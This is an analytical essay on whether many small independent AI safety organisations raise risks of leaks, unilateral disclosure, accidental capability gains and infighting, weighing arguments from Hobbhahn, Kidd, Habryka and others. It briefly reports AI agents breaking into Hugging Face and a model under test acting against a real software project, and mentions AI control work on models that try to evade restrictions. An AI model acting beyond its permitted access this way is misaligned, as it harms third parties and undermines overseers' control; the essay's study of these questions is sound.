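# Risks of having many independent AI safety organisations: information leaks, unilateral action and accidental capability advances

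## How AI safety came to have many small organisations, and what people fear from them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. Much of this work happens in small organisations independent of AI companies and governments, many of them founded since about 2023. Some in the field worry that each new organisation could leak dangerous information, act rashly, speed up AI by accident or start a quarrel. Others reply that the field is far too small for its task, that such harms are rare or minor compared with what the AI companies do, and that a few large organisations would tend to fail together.

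An independent AI safety organisation is one whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI and which is not part of a government or a frontier AI company. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. Independent organisations include university research groups and some start-ups that sell safety products.

### What the organisations do

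Evaluators test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The best-known independent one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, which Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI in 2022. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to assess their newest models and had 35 staff in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report relayed in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

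Interpretability researchers study which computations inside a neural network produce its answers. Timaeus, which started in 2023, studies how a network's internal structures form during training. The Alignment Research Center's few researchers work on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. MATS trains newcomers by pairing them with experienced researchers for some months. In policy, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) has worked out how an outside party could check whether an AI company is keeping its own safety commitments. Grassroots campaigning is a younger branch. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, collected profiles of the campaign groups in November and called their work arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, given its urgency and potential.

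AI companies have their own safety teams, which work alongside the people who train the models. These teams can study a system long before its release, but they work for the firm that sells it. Outside groups normally need the company's permission to study an unreleased system. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

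Government institutes also differ in having public money and an official brief. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, concentrates on evaluating the most advanced models. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues run a shared office for safety researchers in London. When people asked whether the institute made them redundant, they answered that their office was for fundamental research and that one of their tenants, the evaluator Apollo Research, was already a partner of the institute.

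### From a handful to about a hundred

Before 2020, AI safety had only a few dedicated organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley from 2016. New organisations then formed more quickly, with Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center starting in 2021, the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and METR and Apollo Research in 2023.

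By 2023, far more people wanted to work on AI safety than could find a job in it. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) argued for founding new organisations, and put the number of people working full-time on alignment at between 100 and 500. Hobbhahn had just helped to start Apollo. From the applications he saw there and the rejections he heard about elsewhere, he guessed, without a solid method, that usable talent exceeded the available places by a factor of 2 to 20. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the high figure was for those who would need up to six months and a good mentor. Funding was also tight, partly because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had been a source of donations, collapsed in late 2022.

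Founders soon had more help. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office run by Fox and colleagues, opened in September 2023 and took in Apollo, the interpretability start-up Leap Labs and several training programmes. Fox and colleagues listed what a group of two or three people struggles to arrange: a legal entity that can receive grants, visas, co-founders, and someone nearby to criticise ideas. Some researchers were also uneasy in ordinary shared offices, where strangers could overhear conversations about sensitive work. Training programmes grew too. In 2026, research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in a single year, and some graduates go on to start organisations, as Apollo's founders did after MATS.

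Incubators came next. These programmes help founders of new organisations find partners, money and advice. Catalyze Impact ran its first one in London in the winter of 2024/25 with eleven organisations, at least seven of which had a single founder.

Their plans had little in common beyond the general aim. Wiser Human and Luthien worked on AI control, which means designing restrictions and monitoring that would hold even if a model tried to get round them. Anchor Research wanted to test how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks. Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company set out to automate safety research with large numbers of AI agents, and Thibodeau expected AIs to make up over 99 per cent of his employees. Live Theory proposed a new research method, and Aintelope simulated brain-like mechanisms to see whether cooperative behaviour would emerge from them. TamperSec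 was building a box for AI hardware that erases a secret key when it detects physical interference. Netholabs recorded the brains of freely moving mice as a step towards emulating a whole brain in software. More Light protected insiders who speak out against AI companies, and the AI Leadership Collective ran fellowships for those companies' employees.

Three of the eleven had chosen to be for-profit companies from the start. The sums they asked for were small by AI industry standards. Anchor could use as little as $50,000, Lyra wanted $100,000 for six months, and TamperSec hoped for the most, up to $2 million.

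By September 2025, roughly 70 groups did technical AI safety research, with about 600 full-time staff, an average of about nine each. Another 45 groups, with about 500 staff, worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the total across both kinds of work was nearer 400 people. A little over a fifth of the 2025 staff worked inside AI companies or for governments, which leaves fewer than 900 in independent organisations. These figures are rough, and they leave out many university researchers who do safety work without calling it that.

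*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a more recent attempt at a census, came out of several weeks spent mapping the whole field for MATS that spring. It leaves the totals to a formal report but shows why any total is uncertain. Many of the organisations' websites had only a statement about the problem and a contact address. One funder was listed in senior positions at four organisations, so a simple headcount would include him four times. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles expenses for 26 research groups, and many of its projects concern dangers other than AI. The organisations also varied widely in size and purpose, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 employees, to a four-person initiative that brings Buddhist thought to AI ethics.

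MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the shortage is now of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still cannot fill its posts. Barnes told Business Insider that she can raise the money she needs but cannot find enough people. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock-market listings, Stan reported. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but even a small share would be a lot for a field this size.

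### The four feared harms

The first fear is that sensitive information will leak. Suppose a four-person evaluation organisation gets early access to an unreleased model and finds prompts that make it write working malware. One of its contractors saves the transcripts in a folder that anyone with the link can open, and a criminal group finds them. The organisation was a point of failure, meaning a person, organisation or system whose single mistake is enough to cause the harm.

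The malware prompts are an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard, often shortened to infohazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, though they can also cause harm.

Only part of Bostrom's long catalogue bears on AI safety work. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the text of those prompts. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes it is enough to learn that somebody has succeeded. An *attention hazard* can come from material that is already public. Anyone who wants to do harm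 has countless methods to choose from, and a warning about the most potent ones shortens the search. This is awkward for safety researchers, because a large part of their job is pointing out the worst weaknesses. Bostrom also noted that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea shows an adversary that the idea is worth having.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by their effects, and one group covers the harm done when information reaches an enemy or a competitor. In an *enemy hazard*, information strengthens someone who may attack us. In an *intellectual property hazard*, a firm's competitive position weakens because another firm obtains its secrets. An organisation that works closely with AI companies could cause both with one document that helped a criminal misuse a model and a rival company train a stronger one. Bostrom was cataloguing these harms, and he expressly did not try to judge how common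 or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of sharing information.

Founders know about the problem. Nonlinear, an earlier incubator, summarised the main writings on information hazards before it launched any projects. In Catalyze's cohort, Thibodeau planned to share parts of his system only with vetted researchers, both to prevent misuse and to keep his lead over competitors. TamperSec wanted to let buyers query the results of a security assessment without learning how the attacks worked.

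Harmful unilateral action, unlike a leak, is deliberate. Suppose five groups separately discover an easy way to remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model. Four tell the developer privately. The fifth sincerely believes that only a public demonstration will make anyone act, so it posts the method with working code, and the restraint of the other four no longer protects anybody. Philosophers call a situation unilateralist when any one member of a group can take, or block, a step that affects everyone. They use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the tendency of such steps to happen too often when well-meaning actors each decide alone.

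The third fear is that safety researchers will make AI more powerful without meaning to, even if nobody leaks a secret or acts recklessly. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable rather than safer. When safety work has that effect as a by-product, people in the field call this a capability externality. Suppose a group wants to know whether a model could carry out a harmful plan over several days. The model keeps losing track of its task, so the group writes software that stores notes for it and reminds it of its goal. After the test, the group publishes the software so that others can check the result. Within months, companies are using it to make their commercial agents work for longer.

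Safety and capability work are hard to separate partly because customers want much of what safety researchers want. A model that reliably does what its user intends is less dangerous and easier to sell. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that because alignment matters both commercially and for safety, governments and others who act in the public interest should aim their support at the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

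The word "capability" adds to the trouble because, as *When is AI safety research harmful* explains, it has two senses. It can mean how well a system gets the people in charge of it what they want. Safety is then part of capability, since those people presumably do not want a catastrophe. It can also mean the range of things a system can do, which safety research may extend. For example, to learn human values from examples, a machine might need a far better model of human psychology than machines have now, and it could use that model for many other purposes.

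Tools and findings also pass from one kind of work to the other. Hobbhahn gave two examples from safety research, building AI agents in order to evaluate them and discovering how models work inside. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, which is about safety teams within AI companies, adds that colleagues who hear of a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it. That is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, so one piece of research can be both a leak and an accidental advance. When a questioner raised this fear while Catalyze was still planning its programme, its founder, Alexandra Bos, replied that it would select participants for their values and help them choose charters, legal forms and investors that make it harder for an organisation to drift from its purpose.

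The remaining fear is conflict between organisations. For example, two groups might lobby the same parliamentary committee. One wants the state to license large AI models, while the other thinks licences would entrench the biggest companies and asks for stricter liability law. Each tells the committee's staff that the other does not understand the technology, and the committee moves on to another subject because it cannot tell which experts to believe. Groups can fall out over staff, grants or credit just as easily, and because many of them share the same few funders and advisers, a quarrel between two directors could draw in people who had no part in it.

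## The case that each new organisation is another point of failure

The case against founding more safety organisations starts from mistakes that are irreversible and that a single organisation can make however careful the others are. For example, once strangers have copied working instructions for misusing an AI model, nobody can get the instructions back. Every organisation has some chance of making such a mistake in any given year, so the more organisations there are, the more likely it is that one of them will.

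Aaron Scher made a version of this argument about AI companies in a reply to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, an essay on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Scher compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned AIs. He thought a misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one would do good, because attacking is easier than defending. He argued that humans "die easily and never come back to life" and that terrorists often succeed. He concluded that when losses are very bad, society should improve the mix in the urn and draw from it as rarely as possible.

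Scher's point holds even if all the projects agree on what is wise, unlike the unilateralist's curse, which arises because actors judge the same step differently.

A safety organisation's failures are usually less dangerous than the ones Scher considers. An evaluator that leaks a file does less harm than a developer that releases a misaligned AGI. Anyone who applies Scher's argument to safety groups therefore has to argue that a group of perhaps nine people can do enough harm to outweigh its useful work, which Scher did not need to do.

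### The arithmetic

Let *q* be the chance that one organisation causes a serious, irreversible harm within a year, and let *N* be the number of organisations. One organisation gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *q*. If the organisations fail independently of one another, all of them get through with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance that at least one causes the harm is therefore

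1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If *q* is 2 per cent, the yearly chance of harm is 2 per cent with one organisation, 18 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with fifty. It passes 50 per cent at 35 organisations. One organisation running for ten years carries the same total risk as ten running for one year. For fifty organisations to have a combined yearly risk of 2 per cent, each would need a *q* of about 0.04 per cent, one-fiftieth of the original figure.

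The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and it looks too high for any catastrophe that the whole world would notice. About 115 groups were working on AI safety in September 2025. If *q* were 2 per cent, that many groups would have a 10 per cent chance of going one year without a catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of going two. This reasoning doesn't apply to untraced leaks, which could already have happened. Even at 0.1 per cent each, fifty organisations would have a combined risk of about 5 per cent a year, which is a lot if the harm is permanent.

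### What has to be true for the formula to hold

Independence is the most doubtful condition. Small safety groups share funders, advisers, offices and software, so some of their failures will happen at the same time. If all fifty kept their files with the same storage company, and a break-in there were the only way any of them could leak, they would all leak in the same year or none would. The chance of at least one leak in a year would then be 2 per cent, rather than the 64 per cent expected if leaks were independent. The expected number of leaks would still be *N* × *q*, or one a year for fifty organisations. Clustering therefore greatly reduces the risk if the first leak does all the damage, but does very little to reduce it if each leak adds to the damage.

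Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect when harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. Three independent safeguards that each fail 2 per cent of the time will all fail together about eight times in a million. If they share a weakness, they could all fail together as often as 2 per cent of the time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this problem for alignment techniques, which the field increasingly combines in layers because each may fail under some conditions. Organisations can also work as layers, since a second evaluator may catch what the first one missed. The points-of-failure formula leaves this out because it counts each organisation only as a possible source of failure.

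It also gives every organisation the same *q*. Suppose forty-nine careful organisations each have a *q* of 0.5 per cent and one careless organisation has a *q* of 20 per cent. Their combined risk is 37 per cent a year. Closing the careless one would cut that to 22 per cent, about the same reduction as closing 45 careful ones. If real organisations differ this widely, a funder learns more about the risk by finding out which ones are careless than by counting them.

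The formula counts organisations, but the risk may come from people or projects. If fifty groups of nine people merged into one body of 450, and each employee remained as likely to leak something, the chance of a leak would still be 64 per cent. Merging helps only if the larger body controls its people and files better than the small ones did. Forethought raised a similar doubt about combining AGI projects. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer security components overall, and it might provoke larger attacks sooner.

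Finally, one actor has to be able to cause the harm alone. Publishing a dangerous method fits this condition well, but speeding up AI does not, since most safety papers add only a little to what thousands of company researchers are already doing. Supporters of new organisations emphasise this point, arguing that a start-up would struggle to do significant net harm when so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward, unless it became a frontier AI company itself or poisoned the public debate.

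At least one actor has hurt the whole field. The collapse of FTX took away money that many groups were counting on and damaged trust among the people who remained. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) explains why Lightcone was closing a Berkeley office that 500 to 600 people working on extinction risk and related causes had used. In it, Oliver Habryka called FTX the obvious example of how building up the community can do harm. He thought its scale was unusual but its causes were not especially so. Among those causes he counted a loose relationship to honesty and an aggressive pursuit of plans that seemed justified by their results. However, FTX was a large cryptocurrency exchange, not a small safety organisation.

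### Are small, new organisations more dangerous?

The cautious view is stronger if *q* is higher in small, young organisations than in large, established ones. People give four reasons to think it is, some better supported than others.

The first is weak security. Scher pointed out that AI companies differ in how much they care about security, and that the laxer ones will be easier to steal from. In his example, which uses numbers he said he had made up, hackers have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a single central AGI project. With three projects, the hackers would have to divide their efforts, and their chance against each might fall to 33 per cent, but their chance of getting into at least one would be 70 per cent. The same reasoning is plausible for safety groups, because a four-person evaluator can hardly employ a security team. But it isn't based on a record of break-ins, and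 a small group usually has much less worth stealing than an AI company does.

Small organisations may also lack publication review, a check by somebody outside a project on whether its results are safe to release. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that much of the alignment research people could start at once is "dual-use" and calls for an analysis of complicated trade-offs. In an organisation of two, whoever makes that analysis probably also wants to publish the paper. The claim that small groups do without review is mostly asserted, and outsiders can seldom check it because many of these groups publish so little about themselves. Some founders, such as Thibodeau, clearly do think about review.

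The concern that new organisations will have inexperienced leaders has better support. Kidd argued that the field's main shortage was of research leads, people who can choose a problem and keep a project useful as AI changes. He wrote that Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire enough research managers. He added that alignment research has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science, so a leader who is going wrong may not find out for a long time. Most of the organisations in Catalyze's first cohort had only one founder, who would have nobody of equal standing to object to their decisions.

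But a scarcity of good leaders is evidence of waste more than of danger. Kidd later called for many more founders in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), and several experienced people disagreed with him. One wrote that founders must constantly make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to, and that those who judge badly will probably end up with a mediocre organisation. Such an organisation uses up money and staff, but that is much less serious than releasing something irreversible. A harsher critic expected that young people encouraged to start something in AI safety would, by default, end up selling AI companies RL environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks for training models. This critic guessed, without much confidence, that this makes things worse.

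Kidd also argued in his 2023 memo that alignment organisations should stay small and focused, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision. If he is right, a large organisation can also lose track of what its people are doing.

The last reason is pressure to show results. Lyra Research asked Catalyze's funders for enough money to last six months, and a group in that position needs something to show well before the money runs out. A start-up learns from its customers whether its product is good, but a safety nonprofit hears mainly from funders, AI companies and colleagues whose respect it wants, none of whom can easily tell whether its work has made AI safer. In October 2022, Habryka wrote that a substantial fraction of people doing alignment research were mainly trying to make the field "seem legit". He knew a great many of them, but this was an impression,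 and it was about the whole field, not only its smaller organisations. Pressure to show results also doesn't necessarily lead people to publish dangerous work, since they might just as well publish work that is safe and trivial.

Safety testing can itself go wrong. In July 2026, a model being tested at the UK AI Security Institute acted against a real software project. This caused no harm, according to the institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute is a government body, which counts against blaming such accidents on an organisation's small size.

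### Growth, dilution and the wish for larger bodies

The argument so far assumes that *q* stays the same however many organisations there are, but critics of rapid growth think it would rise. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd recalled an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" because its author expected rapid recruitment to lower the standard of people and work in AI safety. Kidd did not name the author. The memo may have been *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community*, known as the PalmCone memo, though this is a guess based on the subject and setting. The PalmCone memo's author wrote it for a private conference of people active in AI alignment and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and warned readers that many of the details were probably wrong.

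One of Kidd's readers explained that dilution might happen when a group grows too fast for newcomers to absorb what the older members know and pass it on, so they learn mostly from other newcomers. Unwritten caution about what to publish, and whom to ask first, could be lost this way. The worry is reasonable because the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so well over half of those working in it in 2025 had been there for three years at most. But we can't tell from headcounts whether these newcomers are more careless than their predecessors.

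In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), MATS, which trains many of the newcomers, described three complaints about programmes like its own as "real and important concerns". The complaints were that these programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, draw in talented people who end up advancing capabilities, and fill the field with naive or overly deferential views. The third bears most directly on *q*, because researchers who defer to the same few mentors are less likely to notice when a mentor is wrong.

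Habryka acted on his doubts by deciding to close Lightcone's Berkeley office, which was costing $70,000 a month in rent. His colleague Ben Pace told the people who worked there in January 2023. Habryka now thought building up the field was likely enough to be harmful that he could not justify the effort and money spent on growing it "pretty indiscriminately". He was at least as troubled by the field's culture and its part in founding the leading AI companies as by the number of organisations, so a smaller field with the same culture and ties to those companies would not have satisfied him.

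Kidd found the fear of dilution hard to understand. He argued that funders and advanced training programmes could keep their standards high however many people applied, and that funders could cut back as a last resort if the field grew too quickly. He added that frontier AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. His harshest critic replied that this growth had been bad for the world and was not a model to follow. Kidd agreed that it was bad, but thought it would be worse if safety researchers failed to keep pace.

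If small organisations are the danger, the natural remedy is to have fewer and larger ones. One commenter in an online discussion of AI research wished that researchers would move into bigger, more closely monitored and more bureaucratic organisations, which would work slowly under compulsory oversight. The commenter saw no way to bring this about, because nobody could expect every independent researcher and small group to give up their freedom voluntarily, and feared that a lone inventor would announce a breakthrough before anyone could suggest keeping it quiet. Yet the commenter also thought the final breakthrough to AGI was four to five times as likely to come from a big laboratory as from a small group or an individual, and hoped that whoever made it would be at least as responsible as DeepMind or OpenAI.

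## The case for many independent organisations

Marius Hobbhahn thought the greater danger was work that nobody was doing. He published *There should be more AI safety orgs* in September 2023, soon after helping to start the evaluator Apollo Research, and said this made the piece "certainly biased". He granted that people who care about a problem should normally join an existing organisation, learn from its senior staff and help it grow, but argued that AI safety was not in a normal situation.

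### Unused talent

Hobbhahn's argument began with a guess that capable people without a post outnumbered the available places by 2 to 20 times. He thought the applicants to Apollo's first recruitment round, which was still open, could alone staff a handful of new organisations. Apollo had no track record, so he assumed that better-known groups were turning away even stronger candidates. The usual alternative was a grant to do research alone. He considered that a stopgap, because hardly anyone with a family or an established career would risk it and most people work better in a team.

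If so many people are idle, little is lost when an organisation fails, because many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work. Some might have joined a company's capabilities team for lack of anything else. Hobbhahn therefore thought that funders would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since the staff would have learned useful skills and could move to another group. He had heard the objection that new organisations might employ people whom the frontier AI companies' safety teams needed. He replied that those companies had far more money, status and computing power, and could probably hire away anyone they wanted.

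Hobbhahn then estimated how fast the field needed to grow, which he called fairly speculative. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000. If alignment is as hard as either, a field of 100 to 500 people has to grow roughly a thousandfold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had publicly given 2040 as her median date for AI that transforms the world. On that timeline, growing tenfold every five years would be enough. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted much of the growth to happen well before then so that people could gain experience, so he estimated that the field needed to grow tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in about four years, but probably not in two.

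If the field had grown tenfold every two years, its roughly 400 people in 2022 would have become more than 12,000 by 2025, but there were only about 1,100. The Manhattan Project was also a doubtful basis for the target, because most of its workers built and ran industrial plants. A research field could need far fewer people and still be much too small.

One of Hobbhahn's readers had once preferred to expand existing organisations, but after asking people at some of them why they didn't simply hire more, concluded that growth is harder than it looks. A bigger organisation takes more managing and changes direction slowly, and one team's bad reputation harms the reputations of the others. Another reader wanted new groups to be subordinate parts of established organisations, with limited access to hazardous information, because every independent group would add a point of failure. That arrangement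 could improve control over secrets, but it would need established organisations with managers to spare, which Hobbhahn thought the field lacked.

Other critics told Hobbhahn that the real shortage was of good research plans and people able to lead them. He answered that people learn to lead by leading, that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's experiments, and that many fairly junior researchers would already make decent mentors. His argument is plausible as long as beginners' mistakes do little harm.

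### Hobbhahn's answer on the downside risks

Hobbhahn accepted that a safety organisation might change course and speed up AI, and that funders should be careful about this. But he thought many organisations posed little risk of it. He wrote that training had become so expensive that any organisation with less than about $50 million probably could not train a model close to the frontier.

The remaining risk was capability externalities, which he admitted many research plans have. He wanted each organisation to estimate how much its results would help safety and how much they would help capabilities, and to consult trusted outsiders about the balance. It could then publish what mainly helps safety and restrict or delay the rest. Funders could reduce the risk further by backing leaders with a record of caring about safety, and plans that are not too closely tied to capabilities.

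These precautions are sensible, but they work best for people who are already cautious. A founder who sees no danger in a result has little reason to ask an outsider about it, and Hobbhahn gave no evidence of how often small groups do ask. The $50 million line also covers only one kind of harm, since leaking a document or publishing an attack method costs almost nothing.

### Founders as multipliers

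Ryan Kidd of MATS returned to the subject in November 2025, by which time the field had more than doubled in size. He opened *AI safety undervalues founders* by warning that it was a lot of "hot takes" without much substantiation and that he was a founder himself. He mainly argued that a good founder multiplies the work of others by recruiting, training and employing them, while the field gives its status and its best salaries to researchers.

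He supported this with growth rates from MATS. Applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and those from would-be fellows by 1.8, but the number of researchers MATS placed in safety work was growing by only 1.25. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growth by a factor of 1.25 a year gives a sixfold increase in that time. A tenfold increase requires a factor of about 1.33 a year, and a hundredfold increase requires about 1.78, which is close to the growth rate of fellow applications.

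The gap shows that interest was growing faster than the number of places. It doesn't show that a lack of founders was the cause, or that the extra applicants were good enough, and Oliver Habryka argued in reply that rapid growth makes good people harder to pick out. One reader offered a better reason to value founders. The gain from joining an existing organisation is the difference between the person hired and the next-best candidate, while the gain from founding an organisation that would not otherwise exist includes every job in it. This reasoning is strongest for an organisation doing something new, since a founder who copies an existing group may only be competing with it for staff.

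Another reader, Cleo, thought AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors like bold founders because an investor can lose no more than the sum invested, while one great success pays for many failures. In AI safety the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible benefit, so a collection of bold, unrelated ventures may not do more good than harm overall. Kidd disagreed about the size of the danger, arguing that a safety start-up can hardly do much net harm while the whole economy is pushing AI forward. His exceptions were a new frontier AI company, perhaps the size of the French developer Mistral, and a toxic advocacy group.

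That argument is a stronger reply to concerns about accidental acceleration than to concerns about leaks and rash disclosures. If one group holds the only copy of a dangerous file, the size of the AI industry does not reduce the harm that releasing it could do.

### Many attempts at an unsolved problem

Another argument for having many organisations is that they can pursue different lines of research, which would be useful even if every talented person already had a job. When Fox and colleagues opened their London office for small safety groups, they described AI safety as a field without an agreed framework, in which the most useful lines of research might not exist yet. Nobody could tell which would succeed, so they planned to support many different ones to "decorrelate failure". They expected some to fail, and wrote that if none did, they would not be diversifying enough. They also wanted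 to house work that companies were not supporting.

Independent lines of research raise the chance of success in the same way that independent points of failure raise the chance of harm. Suppose each line has a 5 per cent chance of solving some essential part of the problem, and one solution is enough. Ten independent lines then have a 40 per cent chance of producing a solution (1 − 0.95^10), and twenty have a 64 per cent chance. If all twenty succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption about how AI systems will work, the chance stays at 5 per cent.

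Separate organisations therefore help only so far as they produce different ideas. One large institute could in principle run twenty different projects, but its director would have to keep funding projects that he or she thinks are wrong. A founder with a separate funder does not need that director's approval. Twenty organisations can also all copy the same fashionable project. One of Kidd's readers feared that incubators and pitching events would lead to this, and advised founders not to start "the 5th evals company". Kidd saw room for more safety evaluators. He counted only three or four of a decent size, a small number for examining large and constantly changing models, and thought newcomers could specialise in biological risks, cyberattacks or the manipulation of people.

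The people making these arguments were closely connected. Kidd belonged to the team that founded the London office, and Hobbhahn, whose organisation rented space there, sat on its advisory board. So their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent endorsements would be.

### Speaking from outside the companies

An employee who believes that a frontier AI company's new model is dangerous has several reasons to keep quiet. The company pays the employee, often partly in shares that could lose value if the public agreed. Confidentiality agreements may forbid disclosure, and a public warning could give the company's opponents material for a lawsuit. Even if the employee is allowed to speak, colleagues might stop sharing information afterwards. In his reply to Kidd, Habryka wrote that the flow of safety researchers into these companies had pressured huge numbers of people to "drastically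 understate" the difficulty and the risks. He gave no measurements, and many of those researchers would presumably say that they judge the risks differently.

Staff at an independent organisation don't need an AI company's approval to call its model unsafe, rank it below a rival's or support a law the company opposes. This also makes their reassurance more credible. When Redwood Research helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, readers could give the findings of its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, more weight than an account by OpenAI's own staff. Having several independent organisations also helps, because a company can more easily refuse to work with one unwelcome critic than with all of them.

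But outsiders can be beholden to AI companies too. OpenAI had invited the investigators in, and an evaluator that wants another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. Money also ties outsiders to the companies, though less obviously. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, are likely to be the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes.

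Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that some funders have adopted rules to protect their independence. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default the shares go to a malaria charity so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in the policies it supports. These rules don't apply to a nonprofit researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic next.

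### The 2023 premises in 2026

In 2023, Hobbhahn was unsure whether funders would pay for new organisations, and Cotra answered him publicly. She was then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical safety research, and she couldn't evaluate all the plausible proposals. The foundation also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training, because seed grants had often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced.

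That caution has largely gone. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders that pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful one. Manifund lists the grants as ranging from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Hobbhahn had hoped for a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for teams of up to five.

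The shortage is now of people who can spend the money well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of advisers to vet projects and find founders. A recruitment appeal has a reason to stress the shortage, but Cotra had described the same problem three years earlier, when there was much less money to give away. If each adviser now has to approve far more money, careless founders may also get funded more easily.

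Hobbhahn's premise about talent now holds mainly for beginners. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and many research fellowships now take fewer than 3 per cent. Some of those rejected must be capable, although acceptance rates can't show how many. The situation seems to have reversed for experienced people. METR has unfilled posts, and Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

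This undermines the claim that almost nothing is lost when an organisation fails. A new organisation needs at least one experienced leader, and in 2026 that person would probably be doing useful safety work somewhere else. If the organisation fails after two years, the field has lost two years of a scarce leader's work. The loss is smaller if the founder comes from a company's capabilities team, and Coefficient Giving hopes to recruit founders from the staff of frontier AI companies.

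Established organisations have also become better able to grow. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant. The research organisation FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Tripling is still far from tenfold growth every two years, but funders in 2026 can more realistically choose between expanding an existing organisation and starting a new one.

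As a statement about what small organisations cannot afford, the $50 million claim is truer now than when it was made. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The most expensive training run on record by July 2026 had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*. If Hobbhahn's threshold had risen by the same factor, it would now be about $500 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $50 million every eleven hours, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

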